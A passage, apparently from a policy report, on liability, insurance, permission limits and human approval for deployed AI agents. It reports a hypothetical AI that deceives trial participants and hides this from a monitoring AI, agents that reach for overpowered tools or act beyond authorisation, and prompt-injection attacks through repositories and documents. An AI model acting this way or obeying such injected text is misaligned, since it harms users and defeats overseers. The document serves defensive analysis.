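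Lawsuits may make companies more careful partly by threatening their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear this reputational harm more than the damages. But much of the harm comes from what claimants' lawyers uncover, so fewer lawsuits also mean fewer revelations. Without a lawsuit, few companies would reveal as much as OpenAI did about the Hugging Face attack.

### Harm that money cannot repair

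Damages can't bring back somebody who died, and after a large enough disaster nobody could collect them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls such disasters uninsurable because the award would bankrupt the company or the harm would stop the courts from functioning. A developer therefore has little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, beyond protecting the value of its own business.

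*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) presents liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In response, Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish or deter, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused far more.

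In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from another AI system that is supposed to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that releasing a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million. The company would therefore pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while the company still existed and a court could still order it to pay.

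The idea is clever, but the figures in the example only work if the smaller accident is certain to happen. If it had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a company looking ahead would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up for that, the award would have to be $20 billion, which very few companies could pay. Most organisations that deploy agents could not pay even $2 billion, so the proposal is really aimed at the largest developers.

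The proposal also faces legal obstacles, some of which Weil raises himself. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times the actual loss. In his example, the punitive part is 200 times the loss. He replies that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a direct response to Weil, objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. It also questions whether courts could find smaller harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risks, and whether such an indirect signal would make anybody much more careful.

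A more basic objection is that companies might learn to prevent only the smaller accidents that trigger the damages. Weil accepts this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online discussion of his proposal. He would base the award on how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk, so that a company would gain little by preventing the smaller accidents alone. That is the right thing to measure, but nobody yet knows how. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk needs some such estimate, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study. This is a fair point against regulators who must guess beforehand, but it also means that the proposal cannot do anything until something has gone wrong.

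### Managers who misjudge small risks

The company in the model knows p(x), but a real company has to estimate it, often without any record of similar accidents. If the managers in the invented example believed the yearly risk was 0.2% instead of 2%, and that the control would remove three-quarters of it, they would value the control at $75,000 even if their company always paid in full.

Managers are unlikely to learn from their own experience that a control is worth its cost. If the risk of an accident is 2% a year, there is about a 90% chance that none happens in five years. A manager who refuses the control saves $1.6 million over that time and gets a good appraisal, even though the decision is a bad one for the company. The manager will very probably have moved on before an accident happens.

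Surveys suggest that insurers may be too optimistic as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) questioned at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, though the comparison is rough because this figure comes from a separate survey. In a third survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they were worried about errors. Managers can evidently overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it, and some organisations may be giving up useful agents as a result.

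Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because whatever they find may become evidence against them. A deployer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it tests its agent, finds that the agent sometimes ignores a refund limit and launches it anyway, the test results are strong evidence for a claimant. A negligence rule offsets this somewhat, since a court may well consider it careless not to have tested. Still, if testing carries more legal risk than not testing, some companies will avoid testing thoroughly.

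### How contracts move the loss

The company that pays the victim may not be the one that finally bears the loss. A vendor's contract can limit what the vendor owes a customer, for example to a year's fees. The contract can also include an indemnity, which is a promise by the customer to reimburse the vendor if somebody else sues the vendor.

Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The provider wants these customers to bear the loss, but the contract may contain exceptions, and a court might not enforce all of it.

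Suppose a shop buys an agent from a vendor, and a fault in the agent causes a stranger £200,000 of damage. The contract caps the vendor's liability to the shop at £6,000 and requires the shop to indemnify the vendor against claims from others. The stranger agreed to neither term, so neither limits her claim. She can sue the shop, the vendor or both, if the law gives her a claim against them. If she wins against the shop, it can recover at most £6,000 from the vendor. If she wins against the vendor, it can demand the money back from the shop. Either way, the shop loses at least £194,000. But if the shop goes bankrupt, the indemnity is worth very little, and a vendor that has lost in court has to bear the loss itself.

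IMDA's working group agreed that contracts are an efficient way for businesses to settle in advance who carries which risk. Contracts work well for this when both sides understand the risk and can bargain over it. A large bank that has to accept the loss can demand a lower price, test results or a better approval feature, so the vendor still has a reason to improve its product. A small shop that clicks "accept" on the vendor's terms cannot demand any of these, so the vendor has less reason to make the agent safer.

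Organisations can keep trying to shift liability after an accident. Several defendants may face claims over one incident and then sue one another. The Indian Express gives the example of a homeowner who sues a shop over a faulty product, and the shop then sues the manufacturer. When one of Meta's models hacked another company during security testing, Meta said that Irregular, the contractor running the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. Whatever Meta's contract with Irregular says about such mistakes, it cannot limit the hacked company's claim.

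### Where jurors put the blame

In the United States, a jury often decides how to divide fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what ordinary people do when part of the blame seems to belong to the AI itself. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four written cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data, and nobody in them meant any harm.

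Participants in the experiment first divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the legal rules that convert these percentages into payments, saw the resulting amounts on a live calculator and divided the fault one last time.

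Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36.3%) put some of the fault on the AI in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and deleted-data cases, where the researchers had made the company's own conduct one of the causes of the harm.

When participants could no longer assign a share to the AI, they often gave its share to somebody other than the company behind it. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second phase, that participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The company's share fell, although it was the obvious candidate to answer for its own system. Suppose the victim had lost $100,000, each defendant had to pay only its own share and the user had no money. The victim would receive $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had taken over the AI's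 share.

If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, as an employer would for an employee, then blame "leaked" to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). But some participants had scaled up everybody's share in proportion, as American courts commonly do when a defendant cannot pay. Against that baseline, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The lower figure is the better evidence that people were actively shifting blame, while the higher one is more relevant to what victims might lose.

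Learning the legal rules made little difference. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that would have changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without such thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely introduce joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the careless companies or users. This would help a victim when blame shifts to a user without money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

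Real jurors hear evidence from both sides and argue with one another for hours, while these participants read a paragraph alone. Offering them the AI as a possible culprit may also have prompted them to blame it, and the study had no comparison group without that option. Nguyen and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that offers the AI system. A shop that operates somebody else's agent is closer to their "user", so some of the shifted blame could fall on the shop.

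### What insurers cover

Insurance could help with several of these problems. It gives victims a fund to claim against even if the company is poor, and it gives the insurer a financial reason to estimate the risk correctly. But most current coverage is what Trout and colleagues call "silent coverage", meaning general policies for cyber-attacks, professional mistakes or injury to third parties that never mention AI but may cover what an agent does. A company with such a policy may not learn whether it covers an agent's actions until it makes a claim.

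Insurers have begun to close that gap by excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, produced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content, including text and code. An agent built on a language model would fit that definition, even if the damage came from its actions rather than its writing.

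A few specialist insurers now sell cover that names AI explicitly, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a policy of its own. It can include invented answers, leaked data and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. That would be plenty for a shop, but Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten or a hundred times as much. They also describe the current products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in a bigger market, but this is hardly a sales pitch.)

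How a policy counts losses matters as much as its limit. Suppose a shop's refund agent makes the same mistake with 3,000 customers and each loses £50, for a total of £150,000. If the shop must bear the first £1,000 of every loss, the policy pays £149,000 if this counts as one loss, and nothing if it counts as 3,000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and policyholders fought over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

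Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This is sensible for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but it removes deployers' cover for some of the accidents they can do least about. The parties would also have to establish whether the model or the deployer's settings caused the mistake, which they often couldn't do without good logs.

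### Premiums that reward controls

Insurance makes a company more careful only if care makes the insurance cheaper. For example, an insurer might cover the full $50 million for the earlier company, which has $30 million and whose accidents lead to a payment half the time. If the premium equalled the claims the insurer expected to pay, it would be $500,000 a year without the control and $125,000 with it. The control would then save the company $375,000 in premiums, so it would be worth buying for $320,000.

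But the company has little reason to take out the policy. With the control and the insurance it would pay $445,000 a year, while being careless and uninsured costs it an expected $300,000. Much of the premium would cover losses the company could never have paid itself. Shavell found that this puts poorer companies off insurance, and that in his model a company will buy it only if it dislikes risk enough and has enough assets to lose.

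The effect also depends on whether the insurer can see the safeguards a company uses. If it charges everybody the same premium, an insured company gains nothing from being careful. A locked storeroom is easy to check, but habits are harder. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that might miss how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Agents have both kinds of safeguard. An insurer can confirm in a few minutes that a payment tool has a £100 limit, but it is much harder to find out whether the employee who approves larger refunds actually reads the requests.

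Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask what the agent can do without a person, who manages the risk and how well that person understands it. Underwriters should also look at test results, records of past incidents and near misses, and how often human reviewers overrule the agent. Because customers fill in questionnaires wrongly, sometimes on purpose, the insurer should also test the agent and keep testing it. The resulting scores would partly replace the accident statistics insurers normally use, because those go out of date quickly when agents change every few months.

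This plan is plausible, but little of it has been put into practice so far. To set a fair discount, an insurer needs to know how much a control reduces losses. Test scores are only a proxy for that until there are enough claims to check them against. Applying for cover may still help a deployer, because it has to write down what its agents can access and who is watching them.

### Proposals for compulsory cover

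If companies with little money won't buy insurance, a legislature can require them to, as most American states do with drivers. In the invented example, a compulsory policy with a visible discount would make the company buy the control. The policy would fix the low A but would not change q. If only 40% of accidents led to a payment, the company would save $300,000 on its premium and would again choose not to buy the control.

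A requirement can also backfire. Suppose the company had $45 million. Without insurance, the control would save it $337,500, so it would buy the control. If the law made it take out full cover from an insurer that could not tell whether it had the control, the control would save it nothing and it would drop the control. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such rules can keep businesses with few assets out of activities they ought to be allowed to carry on. For example, a small charity that uses an agent to sort donations might not find an insurer.

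Most proposals for AI concern developers and much larger disasters. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise the money itself could not release the model. Weil argues that this would also help when developers misjudge the risk, because it would involve insurers, who are more cautious. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on nuclear power to argue for clear liability with compulsory insurance, and expects insurers to act partly as regulators by working out which designs are safe.

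In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to insure themselves up to a limit and caps their liability there, so the public bears much of the risk of damage above that limit. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that a panel in Washington discussed a similar arrangement for AI in October 2026. The speakers thought the risk would be hard to price because the technology changes so fast and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

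Weil rejects the nuclear model of capped liability for AI. He argues that capping a nuclear operator's liability does limited damage because regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so a cap would remove the developer's incentive to be careful where the public most needs it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the extreme risks and charge developers according to the danger they pose, which would preserve some of that incentive if the government could price the danger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers several layers of compensation, with private insurers paying first, then a national fund, then governments acting together. It warns that state support can let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses.

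None of these schemes would pay a victim who can't identify the agent that harmed them. Victims of road accidents faced a related problem when the driver had neither insurance nor money. New Jersey set up a public fund for these victims and required car insurers to contribute to it. A similar fund for agents could also compensate people harmed by untraced agents, and the organisations that use agents would pay for it through their premiums.

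## Choosing tasks for agents and limiting their permissions

Insurers and compensation funds can pay only after a loss. A deployer can prevent some losses by choosing which tasks to give an agent and limiting what it can access while doing them.

### Whether to use an agent at all

Many office tasks don't need an agent. If a shop refunds every order that a customer cancels within an hour, a fixed script can issue the refunds the same way every time. An agent is more useful when requests arrive as free text and vary too much for anyone to write rules. IMDA's framework (version 1.5, May 2026) advises companies to weigh the risk of each use against its benefit and says that fixed workflows suit some tasks better.

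The framework splits risk into impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). The table applies its main factors to a shop.

| Factor | What it raises | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Impact | The agent sees order numbers | It sees names and addresses, and remembers them between sessions |
| Write access | Impact | It looks up orders | It changes orders or pays out money |
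| Irreversible acts | Impact | It drafts an email | It sends the email to a customer |
| Tolerance for error | Impact | It summarises internal meetings | It makes payments |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It follows a fixed procedure | It works out its own steps |
| Complexity | Likelihood | One agent takes a few steps | Several agents hand work to one another |
| Outside suppliers | Likelihood | The shop built the agent and can inspect it | A vendor runs it and discloses little |
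| Outside content and systems | Both | It reads the shop's own policy documents | It reads customers' emails and the web |

IMDA doesn't weight these factors, so two companies could assess the same agent differently. The list is probably more useful for redesigning a task than for scoring it. A shop worried about a refund agent could have the agent sort complaints and draft replies while an employee sends the money. That would save much of the work and remove most of the payment risk.

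IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted text could move through a system. The shop would trace a customer's email from the inbox to the model, into the agent's memory and to every tool the model can then call. If a path reaches the payment service, a stranger can try to influence the shop's payments by emailing it.

### How Dayos divided its work

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT help-desk software with an agent. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

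About 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status enquiries, went into the lowest tier. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent investigates and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include releases to live systems, security changes and changes to permissions.

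Access requests seem misplaced in the lowest tier, where Dayos treats every action as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access a minute after the agent grants it, but someone could copy a confidential file in that minute. Asking the requester to confirm doesn't help if the requester is an impostor, and password resets carry the same risk. Dayos may well have identity checks that IMDA's short account omits.

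The case shows that a company can sort its work this way, but it doesn't show that sorting prevents accidents. Dayos retired the old software in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA gives no error rate for any tier. The percentages are shares of tickets, so the 10% that Dayos kept for people may have carried most of the risk. Dayos sells the platform behind the agent, called Hero, and a press release on CIO Dive (2026) uses the case to promote it.

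### Giving an agent no more access than it needs

If the shop decides to let an agent handle refunds after all, it should first give the agent its own identity, meaning an account that no employee or other agent shares. When an agent logs in as a customer service employee, the shop's records can't show which of them issued a refund. IMDA advises companies to keep all agent identities in one central register, to link each to a person, department or supervising agent, and to record whether an agent was acting alone or for a particular user. Linking each identity to a named person is the most useful option, because somebody has to notice if the agent still has access after the project ends.

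The agent's credentials should expire quickly. IMDA recommends authority that lasts for a limited time or a single session and that the agent can't pass on. If a token for one complaint stops working after fifteen minutes, a copy left in a log file is useless to whoever finds it the next day. The forgotten token at PocketOS would have been harmless if it had expired when its original job was finished.

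Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a particular tool, what inputs the tool accepts, how much data it returns, and what a sub-agent receives. The shop could give its agent an order lookup and a refund tool, but no tool for changing prices. The refund tool could run only after the lookup has found a matching order, and could refund only the original card, up to the price paid. The lookup could return the item, date and price without the customer's address, so that the agent can't email the address to a stranger.

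Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a payroll agent with tightly limited permissions. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details, which stay inside secure hardware that does the calculations. Each month, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

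An agent should get read access before write access. An agent that can only read orders can leak them, but it can't corrupt them or send money. The shop can later add write access one action at a time, such as marking a complaint as resolved.

An agent should not give its users powers they don't already have. IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody can give an agent more access than they have, so an agent working for an employee with a £100 refund limit has the same limit. This rule is harder to apply when one agent serves several people with different permissions, a situation IMDA says current identity systems handle poorly. For example, an agent that remembers a document it read for the finance director might repeat parts of it to a trainee.

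Risky work, such as running code, belongs in an isolated environment with little access to data or the network, and those limits have to actually be in place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions an Anthropic report on pre-release models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. A third party's test environment was connected to the internet, by mistake in some cases and on purpose in others.

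Finally, the shop needs backups that the agent cannot reach. If the live database and its backup are in the same account, the agent can delete both with one token. The backup should have separate credentials, and somebody should occasionally check that it can be restored. The shop can use backups to recover deleted or altered data, but not to reverse a payment or recall an email.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

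If the payment tool enforces a £100 limit, the limit applies whatever the model generates, whereas a limit written in the model's instructions is only part of the text that influences its output, so the agent may exceed it. But IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where nobody can write an exact rule, such as for detecting harmful content.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested what models do when they have more power than they need. They wrote 544 simulated tasks and gave the agent six tools for each one. Any of them could complete the task, but three had needlessly broad powers. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing all checks. The first call to each narrower tool returned a temporary error.

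In more than 30% of their tasks, six of the eleven models used an overpowered tool before trying all the narrower ones. Failures of the narrower tools made this more likely. GPT-5.2 chose an overpowered tool first in 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one narrower tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. This resembles the recorded cases in which an agent used broader access to get around an obstacle.

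Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop them from using overpowered tools. After such training, a small Qwen model refused 86% of the requests in a separate safety test, up from 22%, but its rate of using overpowered tools rose from 50% to 61%. This makes some sense, because updating a personnel record is not harmful in itself.

A written instruction helped more. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks on eight models in October 2026. They told the agent to use the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry after an error. In some runs they also labelled how powerful each tool was. The table shows how often two of the models used an overpowered tool at any point.

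| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Instructions and labels take little effort to add, so a deployer may as well use them. But removing the overpowered tools would have reduced every figure in the table to zero, and the agent could still have completed every task.

These rates don't predict what would happen in a company, because the tools were simulated and every narrower tool failed on its first call, which would be unusual in most workplaces. When nothing failed, two smaller Qwen models used an overpowered tool in only 6% and 8% of tasks. Caution can also make an agent less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used an overpowered tool, but without the instruction it completed only 20% of tasks, mostly because it tried each narrower tool once, reported the errors and stopped.

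### What a hard limit guarantees

Suppose a company's payment agent can send at most €200 per transaction and make at most 20 transactions an hour, and somebody will stop it within three hours of its first wrong payment. The most it can pay out wrongly is

€200 × 20 × 3 = €12,000

however it behaves. The model might misread an instruction, obey an attacker or do something nobody has thought of, and the total would be the same. The company doesn't have to foresee the failure to know how much money is at risk.

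All three numbers matter. Without the hourly limit, the agent could make €200 payments as fast as the bank accepted them. Without a reliable way to stop it, the losses would continue. If nobody checked the account from 6 pm to 9 am, fifteen hours at the full rate would cost €60,000. A daily ceiling would limit the overnight loss.

The company can base the limits on its own records. If its usual payment is €40 and it has never needed more than eight in an hour, limits of €100 per payment and ten payments an hour would rarely block a payment it needs, and they would reduce the maximum loss to €3,000.

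The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The payment service enforces the limits, and the agent has no permission to change them.
- Every way of spending money counts towards the same total. Ten copies of the agent with separate limits could lose €120,000, and a company card saved in the browser would have no limit except its own.
- "An hour" means any period of 60 minutes. If the counter resets on the hour, an agent that goes wrong at 12:59 could make 20 payments before one o'clock and 60 more by 15:59, for a total of €16,000.
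- The three hours start with the first wrong payment, which may be long before anyone notices it, and stopping the agent also cancels any payments still waiting to go out.

The limit caps only the money the agent sends. It wouldn't stop an email that discloses 10,000 addresses. The agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship committed its user to 24,000 francs without making a payment. An agent can also do harm by failing to make a payment, such as staff wages. The company can set similar limits on data. A limit of 50 customer records an hour, for example, would mean that at most 150 people were exposed in three hours. But even one leaked address could be catastrophic for somebody hiding from a violent former partner.

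### Access that nobody meant to grant

A deployer that sets permissions carefully can still overlook some of the agent's access. An agent that runs under an employee's account can usually open whatever that employee can open, including old scripts and configuration files that contain passwords. The deployer can search for such files in advance, and can also keep credentials in a separate service that attaches them to approved tool calls, so that the agent never receives them.

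Unused access is common in the systems that agents join. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, and a vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure measures AI agents, but an agent that is given one of these accounts also gets its unused permissions and may try them.

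Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a reported attack on coding agents connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. The attacker put an instruction in a public repository. The instruction could steer an agent that read it into opening its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. Reading public text, reading private code and publishing are all normal tasks for a coding agent.

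One rule against such attacks is that an agent should never combine untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things in one session. The shop's refund agent combines all three, because it reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends money. The shop could split the work between two agents. One would read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. The other would see only the form and handle the refund. The form can't have a free-text box, because the attacker's instruction could reach the second agent through it.

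A company that splits work among many agents also has to consider what they can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking this across departments at the design stage. For example, a personnel agent might be able to read salaries, and a marketing agent might be able to email people outside the company. Neither could leak the payroll alone, but together they could if they share a folder.

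Sub-agents raise the same issue. An agent may start a sub-agent to summarise a long complaint and pass on all its credentials, including the one for payments. The sub-agent should instead get a new credential that covers only the summary, and anything it spends should count towards the original agent's limits. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would also make sub-agents inherit the session's history, so that if the original agent has read untrusted text, its sub-agents are treated as having read it too. Otherwise an agent could escape a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

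Vendors' agents are harder to restrict because the deployer may not know what they can do. IMDA suggests asking the vendor for keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide these, the company can choose another product or keep sensitive data away from this one. The drug company MSD confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own products by default. This is a sensible default for any company, though an agent confined to the sales software may still have access to every customer record.

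### What narrower access costs

Narrow permissions get in the way of work. The GitHub attack would have failed if the user had given the agent a token that could only read one repository. But the user's next task might be to fix a program, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository. Creating a new token each time is tedious, so people create one that covers everything. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but one common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

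Companies can face the same temptation when they design whole systems. Stability Solutions, which builds record-keeping technology, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible because it helps them coordinate work between teams. It restricts its one public-facing agent to a special set of data, and employees check messages from outsiders before the agent sees them. However, the internal agents choose that data, so the restriction depends partly on a model's judgement.

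*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures both the drawbacks of restrictions and the attacks they leave possible. It uses AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains a hidden instruction to redirect another regular payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that permits tools by name must allow both or neither. A list of permitted tool names left 99 of 609 attacks possible.

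They then tested five more refined designs. They ran the tasks without any attacks to see how many the agent could still complete. Separately, they checked whether each design would allow the tool calls that the attacks needed. The last column counts the attacks that each design left possible. To succeed, an attack would also have to fool the agent into making those calls.

| Design | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks left possible |
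|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model lists the permitted tools and inputs for each task, and revises the list as results arrive | 87.6% | 87.6% | 34 of 609 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 92.4% | 89.0% | 74 of 581 |
| Permission Assistant | A model predicts whether the user would permit each call | 85.6% | 74.2% | 25 of 609 |
| CaMeL | The agent plans before it reads outside content, and software tracks where each input came from | 86.6% | 64.9% | 16 of 609 |
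| AC4A | A model writes a fixed access policy at the start | 85.6% | 50.5% | 46 of 609 |

The fewest attacks remained possible with CaMeL, but the agent completed 21 fewer of the 97 tasks. CaMeL's handling of outside information may explain the drop. In the rent task, it refused the change the user wanted, presumably because the new amount came from the landlord's notice, which is untrusted text. A system that treats all outside information as untrusted will struggle with any task that depends on it, including a great deal of office work.

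Agents completed even fewer tasks with AC4A than with CaMeL, and more attacks remained possible, so a design can be very restrictive without being especially safe. Progent didn't reduce task completion in this test, though completion fell by about five percentage points when a smaller model wrote its lists. Revising the list during a task seems valuable, because when Sharma and colleagues turned that step off, the unneeded access Progent left open, weighted by potential harm, rose by 56%. These results come from one set of simulated tasks, and the designs didn't all use the same agent, so small differences between them mean little.

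Sharma and colleagues also used the correct solution to each task to write a list of permitted calls, specifying every input. With these lists, only one attack was still possible. Nobody knows the correct solution to open-ended work in advance, but a shop nearly does for refunds. The money should go to the original card, once per order, and should not exceed the price paid. Tight permissions are therefore much easier to set for narrow, repetitive tasks than for a general assistant.

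For more varied work, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose permissions that expand temporarily. An agent would start with very little access and could request more, within boundaries its owner had set. Each extension would expire by itself and use up part of a budget. In their illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

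s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination already present. Under the rule against combining untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to act, a session with one of these has a multiplier of 1.5 and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The system would refuse the third outright.

The agent would see these prices and could choose a cheaper route, but the protection doesn't depend on that choice. A separate system would issue the credentials and enforce the budget, which would limit the agent's extra access even if an attacker had taken control of the model. When the budget ran out, the agent would send its owner a single request for everything it still needed, and a person would have to decide whether to approve it. This is still only a design, and how well it would work in practice remains an open question.

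## Human approval, monitoring and the power to stop an agent

When an agent asks for more access, a person has to read the request and decide whether to grant it. A deployer can also require approval for actions that the agent's permissions already allow. Both controls depend on a person paying attention, so they are weaker than a fixed limit in a payment tool. But a person can judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a customer's story about a broken kettle is believable.

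### Actions that should wait for a person

IMDA recommends approval checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as deleting records, sending messages or making payments. An agent should also stop when it does something unusual, for example when it picks a delivery route twice as long as the median route. Users can add their own checkpoints. The shop might let its agent refund up to £50 on its own, but require an employee's approval for larger amounts and for any customer's fourth refund in a month.

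Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to change them, which lasts for one session. If a user approves a command that runs on the computer itself, the approval is permanent for that command or project. This spares users repeated prompts, but a script that was harmless when approved may later change. CodeBuddy prompts the user again if an approved command later looks suspicious, so the protection depends on how well it detects suspicious commands.

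An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If an employee approves a £90 refund to a particular card, the payment tool should check before paying that the amount and the card are unchanged.

IMDA advises companies to deny an agent's action by default when the supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. Waiting can also do harm, for instance when the action is paying staff wages, so each checkpoint needs a deputy who receives the request if the supervisor hasn't answered within a set time.

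### What the reviewer needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows how approval fails when requests are unclear or too numerous. It covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approval off. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows whatever the script contains.

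IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear. CodeBuddy adds a plain-English explanation, so a user who sees a long database command also reads that it will make a compressed backup and leave the original alone. That helps, but a model's explanation can be wrong, so the important facts should come from the tool that will carry out the action. A good request to approve a refund might show the amount, the card, the price paid, the number of refunds this customer has had and whether the shop could get the money back.

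Sometimes a reviewer needs to change an action instead of approving or rejecting it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a second option that gives a person control, so they can change the details first. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer write down a reason before deciding, partly to slow the decision down.

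### How people respond to approval requests

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each command by default. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that the figure had reached 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users had stopped reading them.

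An experiment in the August post is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who got through that many requests may have been the quickest to click, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

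The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so engineers guarding their own company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to promote a feature that replaces these requests. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

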